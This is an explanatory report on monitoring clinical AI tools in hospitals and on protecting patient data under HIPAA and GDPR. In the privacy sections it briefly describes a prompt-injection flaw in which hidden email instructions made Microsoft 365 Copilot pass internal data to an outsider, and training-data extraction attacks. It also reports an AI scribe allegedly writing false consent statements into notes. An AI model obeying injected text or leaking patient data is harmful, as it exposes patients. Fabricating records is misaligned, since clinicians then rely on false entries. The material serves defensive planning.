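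At Duke, clinicians can save a prompt in the Scout tool as a reusable task, and Yeh and colleagues report that the amount of monitoring depends on how many people use it. To share a task with up to about five users, the local team must show more than 85% success in at least five patient cases. That is a weak test on its own, because a task that fails one case in three would still succeed in all five about 13% of the time. Sharing with up to about 20 users requires at least 30 graded runs. Approval for the whole health system requires continuing automated fact-checks, consistency checks and audits by a second model. By August 2026, only 2 of 752 saved tasks had reached that stage. The safety of the others depended mainly on clinicians reviewing each answer, though Duke also logs every run of a saved task.

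Published figures for the staff cost of monitoring are scarce. ChatEHR's model fees came to about $1,500 a month, but clinicians' time costs far more. Keyes, asked how to scale up human grading, said of clinicians' hourly rate that "whatever number you're thinking of, it's too low". At 15 minutes each, grading Stanford's 719 summaries by hand would have taken about 180 hours, or 15 hours a week. Keyes and colleagues list the cost for health systems with limited resources as an unsolved problem.

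### Complaints, incidents and recalls

Users' complaints are much easier to collect than graded samples, but few users complain. At the Cliniques universitaires Saint-Luc in Brussels, clinicians could rate every reply from a chatbot that the hospital runs on its own servers. Griot, Vanderdonckt and Yuksel report in *Implementation of Large Language Models in Electronic Health Records* that 28 physicians in a one-month pilot rated 47 of 815 replies (5.8%). The hospital then released the tool to all departments, and 1,028 people used it in 14,910 conversations over five months, but the volume of feedback fell. At Stanford, about 5% of users give any feedback.

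The comments that did arrive were useful. Several physicians in Brussels complained of omissions, one of which was traced to pathology reports that the hospital's software hadn't indexed correctly. Ratings alone can mislead, because a reply that contains an error may be counted as a success. One physician gave a reply a thumbs-up and then commented that it had named the wrong muscle in describing an eye operation.

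Clinicians' reports are a weak way to detect a rising error rate, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose a tool writes 1,000 notes a week and 2% have a major error. If clinicians notice half of the 20 errors each week and report 5.8% of those they notice, the hospital receives about 2.3 reports every four weeks. If the error rate doubles, it receives about 4.6. But five or more reports would arrive by chance in about one four-week period in twelve, even if the error rate had not changed. Reports can also fall while errors increase if clinicians tire of reporting.

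*Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* also concludes that complaints and "sentinel events" (serious, unexpected harm to a patient) are unlikely to be enough on their own. Duke-Margolis' *AI Safety in Health Systems* (2026) adds that existing patient-safety systems often depend on clinicians, patients or relatives noticing that something went wrong. For example, a patient who never sees a summary can't report that it left out last year's biopsy.

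User reports are still the best way to learn about faults that nobody thought to sample for. Duke built a reporting form into Scout after the retrieval fault of May 2026, because informal channels became too slow as use grew. At Saint-Luc, the project team sorts reports as they come in and reviews them at a monthly meeting, with clinical reasoning errors and failed retrievals first.

A hospital also needs to know which patients a fault may already have affected. When a control fails in a laboratory, staff go back to the last good control and decide which patients' tests to repeat. Doing the same for a language model requires a log that links each output to the patient, the user and the configuration. Duke's log of saved tasks makes this possible. If an alarm sounds after four weeks at 1,000 notes a week, the hospital may have 4,000 notes to consider, but it can narrow the search to notes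 with the type of error it found.

Public records of incidents are sparse. Duke says it could not compile a complete series of incidents, and its two documented faults were found during testing. In the United States, a manufacturer that corrects or removes a device to reduce a risk to health must generally tell the FDA within ten working days, and the FDA publishes recalls. These rules don't cover a scribe that isn't a device, so its supplier can repair a fault without telling anyone unless the contract requires it. Few cleared devices contain a language model, so recall records are unlikely to reveal much about how these models fail. NSW Health's *AI system implementation issues and risk mitigation*, a regularly updated evidence summary from Australia, includes a proposal for national systems that would detect AI-related harm and tell everyone affected, but it warns that many of the proposals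 it lists are untested in real health systems.

### Less evidence before release, more after it

In its August 2026 discussion paper, the FDA asked whether it should accept "greater premarket uncertainty" about a generative device in return for more monitoring once the device is in use. According to Arnold & Porter, the kinds of monitoring under consideration are rerunning the benchmarks periodically, having clinicians review samples of real output, and watching for drift. The FDA also asked how to divide the work among manufacturers, hospitals, clinicians and professional societies.

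Innolitics argues for relying less on studies before release and more on monitoring afterward. A study before release tests one version of a model on one population, months before launch, and its cost can bankrupt a small company before it has sold anything. Monitoring covers the versions in use and the patients they are used for, and can catch failures that nobody predicted. Innolitics proposes comparing the device's output with fresh test data every night. Its clients would benefit from this trade, but the argument has merit. The control chart's delay comes from small samples, which a manufacturer could enlarge by pooling data from all its customers. Suppose a device makes a dangerous error in one draft in 10,000. A study of 300 cases would have a 97% chance of missing it. A hospital grading 200 drafts a week would see one such error every 50 weeks on average, while 100 such hospitals together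 would see two a week.

That argument depends on manufacturers monitoring their products and hospitals being able to share results. Dolin and colleagues cite a review that found only 9% of FDA-registered AI health tools had a plan for surveillance after release. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* warns that separate data systems may limit monitoring across organisations. Kayla Cristales, a lawyer at Haynes Boone, told MedTech Dive that the FDA may rely heavily on the companies for updates. A company has less reason to look hard for errors once its product is on sale than it did when clearance depended on the results.

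Lenz notes that earlier FDA guidance already allowed data collected after release to settle some remaining questions about effectiveness, but in her experience the agency has been reluctant to use that option. She also thinks some of the monitoring ideas may need new legal powers, and that the FDA may have to update its quality rules to cover drift.

The tradeoff could also move costs from manufacturers to hospitals. The American Hospital Association told the FDA that monitoring "should not be overly burdensome and resource-intensive" and pointed to disparities between hospitals, according to 24x7, a trade magazine. A hospital that discharges two patients a day needs 14 weeks to collect 200 summaries. At that pace, the chart described above would take about a year on average to detect a doubling of errors. Small hospitals would therefore be using a less tested device with little ability to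 detect a rise in errors promptly.

Whether the trade is reasonable therefore depends on how quickly monitoring detects a fault and how much harm the fault does in the meantime. For software that drafts text for a clinician to check, a few weeks of extra errors may be tolerable if the manufacturer pools the data and pays for the grading. The trade is much harder to justify for software that tells patients at home how much insulin to take, because one wrong dose can put someone in hospital the same night, before a weekly chart could show a problem.

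## Protecting patient data

Grading 200 drafts a week requires keeping those drafts, along with enough of each patient's chart to check them. Quality control therefore creates copies of patient data in addition to those created by the model request. A single visit can produce both kinds of copies. For example, a 58-year-old teacher with atrial fibrillation sees her cardiologist, who uses an AI scribe that relies on a hosted model. During the visit, she mentions that her husband drinks too much.

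### One visit, from the microphone to the supplier's servers

The audio recording of a visit contains more than the clinical note will. If a patient mentions their husband's drinking at a cardiology appointment, it probably won't appear in the note, but it will be on the recording without his consent. The simplest control is to delete the audio once the clinician has signed the note. A button to pause the recording also helps.

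The software then assembles the prompt, which may include the medication list, old letters or, for a summariser, years of notes. If it fetches the wrong chart, the draft may describe another patient. Limiting retrieval to the documents and dates the task needs reduces what can leak at every later step.

Encryption hides the words of a prompt and its answer as they travel over the network, but not the size and timing of the messages. Chat tools usually send an answer a few tokens at a time, so these form a pattern that an eavesdropper can record. In *Whisper Leak* (2025), Microsoft researchers trained software to recognise the topic of a conversation, though not its text, from this pattern alone, and it worked on most of the 28 models they tested. An AI scribe can avoid most of the problem by sending the whole note at once, since nobody needs to read it as it is generated.

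The supplier's servers have to decrypt the prompt, because the model calculates with the actual tokens. Strict access controls limit which staff and programs can read it there. Tools that can also search or send messages carry the further risk of leaking data. In June 2025 the security company Aim Security described a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, since repaired, that let hidden instructions in an email make the assistant pass internal data to an outsider. A referral letter could carry similar instructions. Ordinary software, rather than instructions in the prompt, should therefore control which records the model can fetch and where it can send anything.

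Servers often cache a long prompt, keeping the intermediate results for minutes or hours so that they can answer follow-up questions faster. If customers share a cache, one can test whether another recently sent a prompt with the same beginning by checking whether the answer arrives sooner. Gu, Li and colleagues (2025) detected such sharing at seven suppliers in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*. A separate cache for each customer removes this timing leak. Using the leak to find a patient's data would require guessing the start of their chart, which would be hard, so ordinary bugs may be a greater risk. In March 2023 a fault in a caching program showed some ChatGPT users the titles of other people's conversations.

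In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic by default kept prompts and outputs sent through their APIs for up to 30 days, mainly to look for misuse. Error-reporting software at the hospital, the AI scribe company or the model supplier may also keep a copy of any failed request. The supplier's staff may read prompts that an automatic filter has flagged. A filter that looks for self-harm, violence or drug-making could easily flag a psychiatric or toxicology note, so staff may be most likely to read some of the most sensitive notes. A contract can rule out both storage and human review.

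The supplier might also train a future model on the text. Deleting a log is easy, but nobody can reliably remove one patient's note from a trained model's weights. Hospitals should read the contract closely, because a promise such as "We never train on identifiable patient data" may leave the supplier free to remove the names and train on the rest. Under US law a supplier may de-identify patient data for its own purposes only if the contract allows it, so the hospital can refuse permission.

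### What HIPAA requires of the hospital and its suppliers

The main US health privacy law is the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA). It binds most health care providers and insurers, called covered entities, and the companies that handle identifiable patient data for them, called business associates. A hospital doesn't normally need the patient's permission to use her data for treatment, but it must have a business associate agreement with the scribe company. The agreement commits the company to:

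- use the data only as the contract or the law allows
- protect the data and report breaches and unauthorised uses
- hold its subcontractors to the same terms
- help the hospital when patients ask to see or correct their records
- return or destroy the data when the contract ends, if feasible

A supplier needs to sign a business associate agreement even if it says it can't read the data, because the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) treats even a cloud company that stores encrypted records without the key as a business associate. A company that supplies an AI scribe also needs an agreement with the developer or cloud platform that runs the model. The hospital doesn't sign that second agreement, so it should ask for evidence that the agreement exists and covers the exact service in use, since suppliers often leave some features out.

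HIPAA's minimum-necessary rule requires an organisation to make reasonable efforts to limit the data it uses or discloses to what the purpose needs. The rule exempts disclosures to a clinician for treatment, so the cardiologist may send a surgeon the teacher's whole chart. A scribe company is not a clinician, so on a cautious reading the limit applies to it. The limit is hard to apply to record summarisers that search for forgotten facts, because nobody can tell in advance which documents matter. But the rule requires only reasonable efforts, so a hospital can defend a fixed window of records, such as Duke's two years, if it has written down why the task needs it.

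HIPAA's Security Rule covers electronic data and requires a risk analysis, access controls and records of system activity. It treats encryption as "addressable", so an organisation can use an alternative if it documents why encryption isn't reasonable. In January 2025, HHS proposed to make encryption and multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides the password) mandatory, with few exceptions. The 2024 breach at Change Healthcare, a company that processes medical claims, is a strong argument for the proposal. Attackers used stolen login details to enter a system without multi-factor authentication, and the breach affected about 190 million people.

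HHS had planned to finish the new HIPAA Security Rule in May 2026, but Alston & Bird's *HHS Office for Civil Rights Delays Final HIPAA Security Rule Until 2027* (2026) reports that the date is now July 2027 and that a final rule still looks likely in some form. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *HHS Updates HIPAA Rulemaking Timeframes* (2026), the project has moved from the "final rule stage" to "long term actions". Clark Hill's *HHS Moves HIPAA Security Rule Overhaul to Long-Term Agenda* (2026) adds that such dates are planning estimates and that the existing rule applies in the meantime. A five-year contract signed now could easily outlast the existing rule, so it seems sensible for the contract to require encryption and multi-factor authentication.

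The HIPAA Privacy Rule has just changed. The final rule was published on 19 November 2026 and takes effect on 19 January 2027, according to the Government Accountability Office's review, *Department of Health and Human Services*. Organisations then have 180 days to comply, until mid-July 2027, and longer to amend qualifying business associate agreements (Pennic 2026, *HHS Issues Final HIPAA Privacy Rule*). The deadline for giving patients their records falls from 30 days to 15, with one possible extension.

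The shorter deadline matters for AI tools because patients have a right to the records a provider uses to make decisions about them. If a cardiologist chose a blood thinner partly on the basis of a stored AI summary, the patient may be entitled to that summary. A hospital that stores AI outputs has to decide which ones count as these records and be able to find them within 15 days.

### The European Union's rules

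The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) bans processing health data except in listed cases. One exception covers care provided under the responsibility of professionals bound by secrecy. A European hospital therefore doesn't usually need a patient's explicit consent to use a summariser, but it must tell patients how it uses their data. It must also write an assessment of the privacy risks before processing health data on a large scale.

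The hospital is the "controller", which decides why and how to process the data, and the supplier is the "processor", which acts on the hospital's documented instructions. Their contract resembles the American one and must cover confidentiality, security, deletion, audits and the hospital's approval of subcontractors. A supplier that trains its own model on the prompts goes beyond those instructions and becomes a controller for that use. It then needs its own legal basis and its own exception to the ban on processing health data, which it would struggle to find.

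Other differences affect how a hospital sets up a tool:

- The hospital must report most breaches to the data protection authority within 72 hours. HIPAA allows up to 60 days for telling patients.
- Sending data to a server outside the EU needs a separate legal ground.
- Data may not be kept in identifiable form for longer than the purpose requires.
- Replacing names with codes does not take data out of the law's reach while the hospital holds the key.

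In September 2025 the EU's Court of Justice eased the rules for recipients of coded data, holding that such data is not necessarily personal data for an organisation that has no realistic means of identifying anyone. A supplier that receives only coded notes might benefit from this, but the hospital that holds the key must still treat them as personal data.

### Personal chatbot accounts

Suppose the cardiologist skips the approved tool and pastes the teacher's chart into a personal chatbot account. The hospital has no agreement with the supplier covering that account, so the paste is an unauthorised disclosure under HIPAA. In Europe, the hospital has lost control of the data with no processor contract in place. This is true even if the answer is excellent or the supplier never reads the chart. Deleting her name first isn't enough, because the dates and record numbers also identify her.

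Consumer terms also tend to give the supplier more freedom to use customers' data than business terms do. In 2025, OpenAI could train on conversations from personal accounts unless the user opted out. Anthropic asked consumer users whether it could train on their chats, and kept the chats for up to five years if they agreed. Neither company trained on business customers' data by default. Hospitals can block consumer sites on their own networks, but clinicians can still reach them on their phones, so an approved tool that works well is probably better protection.

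The teacher can put her own records into any app she likes, although her cardiologist may not, and the new Privacy Rule makes this easier for her. *New HIPAA rule strengthens patients’ access through personal health apps* (Health Data Management, 2026) explains that the rule separates apps that mainly serve the individual from products that act for a healthcare organisation. Once her records are in the first kind of app, HIPAA generally no longer protects them, although consumer protection law and some state privacy laws may. One company can offer both kinds of product under similar names, so staff who recommend an app to patients should know which kind it is.

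### Consent to recording

Recording laws, as well as HIPAA, determine whether a cardiologist may record a visit. Federal law allows a recording if one participant agrees to it, but about a dozen states, including California, generally require everyone's consent to record a confidential conversation. In those states, a hospital that records a visit without everyone's consent can break the law even if its business associate agreement complies with HIPAA.

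In a lawsuit filed in San Diego in November 2025, a patient named Jose Saucedo alleges that Sharp HealthCare used a scribe from the company Abridge to record his appointment without his consent, and that his notes falsely stated he had been told about the recording and had agreed to it. If the allegations are true, the statement about consent is also a quality failure, because the record describes a conversation that never took place. The complaint estimates that more than 100,000 patients may be affected. California's recording law allows damages of $5,000 per violation, so one violation for each of 100,000 patients would come to $500 million.

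Contract terms can affect these cases too. In *Ambriz v. Google*, a case about AI software that listened to customer-service calls, a federal judge in California declined to dismiss the claims in February 2025. The judge reasoned that a supplier able to use the calls for its own purposes could count as an outside eavesdropper, even if it hadn't yet used them that way. Other courts have asked whether the supplier actually used the data. A clause that bars reuse therefore gives the hospital some protection against both recording and privacy claims.

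The safest routine is to ask the patient, and anyone with her, for consent at the start of each visit. Staff should enter the answer in a separate field that the model can't write to. A patient who refuses should get the same visit with a typed note.

### How much de-identification misses

HIPAA offers two ways to de-identify a record. A qualified expert can determine that the risk of identification is very small, or the hospital can use the "safe harbor" method and remove 18 kinds of identifier. These include names, phone numbers, record numbers, voice prints, dates more precise than a year, and most places smaller than a state. Under safe harbor, the hospital must also not know of any way to identify the patient from what remains.

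Software removes identifying details from patient records well but not perfectly. The neural network in *De-identification of patient notes with recurrent neural networks* (Dernoncourt, Lee and colleagues, 2017) found 99.25% of the identifying words in one set of hospital notes and 97.38% in another. In *Deidentifying Medical Documents with Local, Privacy-Preserving Large Language Models* (Wiest and colleagues, 2025), Llama 3 70B running on local machines removed 99.24% of the identifying characters from 250 German clinical letters.

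These rates sound safer than they are, because a note contains many identifiers. If software catches 99% of them and a note holds 20, the chance that it catches all 20 is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%. The other 18% of notes still leak at least one. This assumes that misses are independent:

| Share of identifiers caught | Notes with 20 identifiers that leak at least one |
|---|---|
| 97.4% | 41% |
| 99% | 18% |
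| 99.9% | 2% |
| 99.95% | 1% |

De-identification software's misses are unlikely to be independent. If the software doesn't recognise an unusual surname, it will probably miss it every time it appears. For the same number of misses, clustering exposes fewer notes but reveals more in each. In the extreme case, the software would miss every identifier in 1% of notes and none in the rest. With or without clustering, 20,000 notes would contain about 4,000 missed identifiers. A full name identifies a patient far more easily than a single date, so a hospital should measure the miss rate for names separately. It should also use its own notes, because software tuned on one hospital's notes tends to do worse on another's.

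Replacing identifiers with realistic substitutes works better than blacking them out. If the software changes "Mrs Okafor" to "Mrs Lindqvist" but misses one mention, a reader can't easily tell which name is real. Carrell and colleagues called this "hiding in plain sight" in 2013. When substituting identifiers in prompts, the hospital can keep a private list of the substitutions and reverse them in the model's answer.

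De-identification can also damage the clinical content. Software may delete "Parkinson" as a surname, and removing dates hides whether a patient received a drug before or after a bleed. Shifting all of a patient's dates by the same number of days preserves the intervals but loses the season. An AI scribe poses a harder problem because the voice is an identifier. The hospital would have to transcribe the audio on its own machines before de-identifying anything.

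### Recognising a patient without the name

Removing all 18 identifiers from a note can still leave enough detail for a curious reader to identify the patient in minutes. For example, safe harbor allows a note to mention a 58-year-old head teacher in Vermont whose daughter won an Olympic medal, provided that the hospital doesn't realise this is enough to identify her.

Language models make it easier to infer personal details and identities from text. In *Beyond Memorization* (2023), Staab and colleagues gave GPT-4 the comments of 520 Reddit users, and its first guess about traits such as location, income and sex was right up to 85% of the time. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026), Lermen and colleagues built a system that matched pseudonymous accounts to the right people for up to 68% of users, and nine in ten of its matches were correct.

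Both experiments relied on people who had written a lot in public, so their figures don't apply to patients. But *Paradox of De-identification* (2026) reports similar evidence from clinical notes, where a model could predict a patient's neighbourhood after the researchers had removed everything except the diagnosis.

The risk of re-identification depends on who receives the notes. A supplier whose contract forbids re-identification has little reason to try it, and it holds the text only briefly. Published notes are available to everyone indefinitely, including people with better models than today's. A hospital could therefore reasonably send the teacher's de-identified note to a supplier but refuse to post it in a public research collection.

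### Extracting patients from a trained model

A language model trained further on clinical text, for example to teach it a hospital's style of discharge letter, may repeat parts of that text to people who never had access to the charts. Ordinary use does not create this risk because it leaves the model's weights unchanged.

Language models can memorise text from their training data. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2021), Carlini and colleagues recovered more than 600 passages of training data from GPT-2, some containing names and contact details. In 2023, Nasr and colleagues spent about $200 to get ChatGPT to reproduce thousands of passages of its training data. They asked it to repeat one word forever, which eventually made it depart from its usual behaviour.

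Results for clinical text are more reassuring, though the tests are old. In *Does BERT Pretrained on Clinical Notes Reveal Sensitive Data?* (2021), Lehman, Jain and colleagues added invented patient names to intensive-care notes, then used the notes to train BERT, a model that fills in missing words. Simple methods for getting the model to connect names with diagnoses recovered nothing useful. The researchers warned that better attacks might succeed, and BERT is a weak test of the risk from current models because it doesn't write text as they do.

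A less serious leak is one that lets an attacker who already has a note tell whether the model trained on it. This would matter if the training set covered, say, only patients of an HIV clinic. Jagannatha and colleagues (2021) tested clinical language models and measured a leak of up to 7%, where zero means that the attacker does no better than guessing. Larger models leaked more than smaller ones, and models that generate text leaked more than models like BERT. Today's models are often larger and generate text, so they may well leak more.

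Duplicated text increases the risk of memorisation, and hospital notes contain a lot of it because clinicians copy yesterday's note into today's. Steinkamp and colleagues (2022) found that about half of the text in 104 million notes from one US health system duplicated earlier text about the same patient. *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks* (Kandpal and colleagues, 2022) showed that models generate passages that occur ten times in their training data about 1,000 times as often as passages that occur once. A model is therefore most likely to memorise paragraphs that clinicians copied repeatedly during a patient's long stay.

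Before tuning a model, the hospital should remove duplicates and de-identify the text. It can also use differential privacy, a training method that adds noise so that no single example can change the model much. But when Lukas and colleagues (2023) used it to tune models on several kinds of text, including reviews of health care facilities, the models still leaked about 3% of the personal details. Differential privacy also tends to make the model less accurate.

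The hospital can measure the remaining risk by adding records of 100 invented patients to the training text and then trying to extract them from the tuned model. If it extracts none, the 95% upper limit on the extraction rate is about 3% for the attacks it tried. Given that uncertainty, it seems prudent to protect the tuned weights as if they were patient records.

### Three ways to run the model

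A hospital that wants to use the teacher's record has three main options:

| Route | What leaves the hospital | Main remaining risk | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted model, contract with no retention | The whole prompt, for as long as the request takes | The hospital can't check that the supplier deletes it | Some features that store files or conversations won't work |
| De-identification before sending | Text without most identifiers | Missed names and recognisable stories | Lost detail, and another step that can fail |
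| Self-hosted model | Nothing | Weak security at the hospital itself | Hardware, specialist staff and possibly a weaker model |

A no-retention agreement can protect patient data from court-ordered preservation as well as theft. In May 2025 a US court hearing the *New York Times*' copyright case ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, and the obligation lasted until September. The order did not affect business customers with a no-retention agreement, because OpenAI had stored nothing to preserve. A promise to delete after 30 days would have been less reliable. The hospital should still ask about exceptions, such as requests flagged for misuse, and about every company in the chain, because a scribe company could keep the audio for a year even if the model's supplier retains nothing.

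Self-hosting keeps patient data away from the model's supplier and makes repeatable output possible. Saukkoriipi and colleagues showed that it can work by running their models entirely offline on patients' records. Their best model, Llama 3.1 70B, needed up to 148 GB of graphics memory at full precision and 54 GB when compressed to 4 bits. The smaller Qwen3 30B lost little accuracy at 4 bits and needed at most 21 GB, which a single graphics card can supply.

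Protecting privacy did not make the answers safe in the Finnish study, where 2.9% of the best model's outputs contained a clinically significant error. In about 1% of responses, one wording of a question got the right answer and an equivalent wording got a clinically significant error. The records were fairly short, at 27,000 tokens or fewer, and most of the models became less accurate as records got longer. Typical Scout tasks at Duke involve about 15 times as much text.

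*A review for navigating the trade-offs* (Sugihara, Milosavljevic and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar view of tools that extract data from clinical text. It favours combining open models, which offer local control and better audit trails, with proprietary ones, which are better at strict output formats and complex reasoning. For example, a hospital might run a small model on its own machines to transcribe visits and handle psychiatric notes, and send long discharge summaries to a hosted model under a no-retention contract. *Safety-Oriented Evaluation of Large Language Models in Health Care* found that published evaluations almost never measure privacy, so the hospital can't use them to determine which route protects patients best.

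For most hospitals, a supplier-hosted model with no data retention is probably the sensible default for drafting and summarising. The model can use the full clinical detail, and a large supplier's security is often better than a small hospital's. De-identification suits tasks that don't depend on identity or exact dates, such as sorting incident reports by theme. Self-hosting is most attractive when the hospital already has the staff to run it, the notes are unusually sensitive, or the hospital wants to train a model on its own text.

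### Keeping enough to check the model

Audits and monitoring need stored prompts and outputs, but privacy law restricts keeping and using them. The GDPR limits how long a hospital may keep identifiable data. HIPAA sets no such limit and allows the use of records for quality assessment, but its minimum-necessary rule applies to that work. Each extra copy also increases the risk of theft. Storage cost is hardly an obstacle. If each of Duke's 80,465 Scout tasks used 0.39 million tokens, the full prompts would take up about 125 GB, which would fit on many phones.

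The hospital and the supplier can reduce the conflict by following different retention rules, with the supplier keeping nothing and the hospital keeping what it needs behind its own controls. Most of a long prompt consists of documents already in the chart, so the log can list their identifiers and versions instead of copying them, and staff can rebuild the prompt when they need it. This works only if the record system keeps old versions and the log points to the right configuration record. The hospital also has to store the draft itself, because a hosted model may not produce it again.

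Hashes can confirm that a rebuilt prompt or a stored draft matches the original without a second copy of the text. However, reviewers can't grade a draft from its hash, and an attacker can recover a short input by hashing every possible value and comparing the results. A century contains only about 36,500 possible dates of birth, which a laptop can test in under a second. Adding a secret key to the calculation prevents this as long as the key stays secret. A plain hash of a patient's record number also doesn't count as de-identified under safe harbor, because it is derived from the identifier.

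How long a hospital keeps drafts should depend on how long it takes to notice a fault. If a hospital grades 200 drafts a week and the error rate doubles from 2% to 4%, there is about a 27% chance that it will not notice within four weeks. If it deletes drafts after four weeks, it would already be losing the first faulty ones. The chance of missing the change falls to about 2% after 12 weeks, so 90 days is a reasonable retention period for a hospital of that size. A small hospital that needs a year to detect the same change would have to keep drafts longer or pool its monitoring with other hospitals.

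Other rules can override this choice, such as the EU AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping the logs of high-risk systems. The hospital also has to stop deleting a patient's drafts when it expects a lawsuit about that patient's care, so it needs a way to keep those drafts while still deleting other patients' drafts. Routine deletion looks much less like hiding evidence if the hospital adopted a written schedule before any dispute.

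Restricting access reduces the harm from whatever data remains. Only reviewers need to open stored drafts, and they need only that week's sample and the relevant parts of the chart. The system should log each time someone opens a draft, and staff should check the log, because a store of drafts from every ward is tempting to anyone curious about a colleague or a celebrity.

Some tests can use synthetic charts, which describe invented patients, instead of real patient data. A hospital can send the same 100 invented charts to a hosted model every day, keep every prompt and output for years, and share them with the supplier when something goes wrong. Clinicians should write or at least check these charts, because a model trained on real notes may reproduce a real patient's details when it generates them.

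Synthetic charts are usually tidier than real ones, with fewer contradictions, copied paragraphs and odd abbreviations, so a model could pass every synthetic test and still fail on real charts. Synthetic charts suit daily checks for changes in the model or its servers, but acceptance tests and weekly samples still need real records. For the regression set, which staff keep for years, a workable compromise is to start with real charts, replace the identifiers by hand and alter the details that make a patient recognisable. With 100 charts of 20 identifiers each, two people can check all 2,000 replacements in a few days.
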